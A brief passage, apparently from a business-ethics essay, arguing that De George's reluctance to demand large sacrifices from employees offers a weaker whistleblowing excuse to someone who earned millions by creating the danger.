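It also weakens the excuse that speaking out would require too great a sacrifice from her. De George was reluctant to demand large sacrifices from employees, and a junior contractor who stumbled on the problem could fairly appeal to that, but the excuse is much weaker for someone who earned several million dollars by creating the danger.
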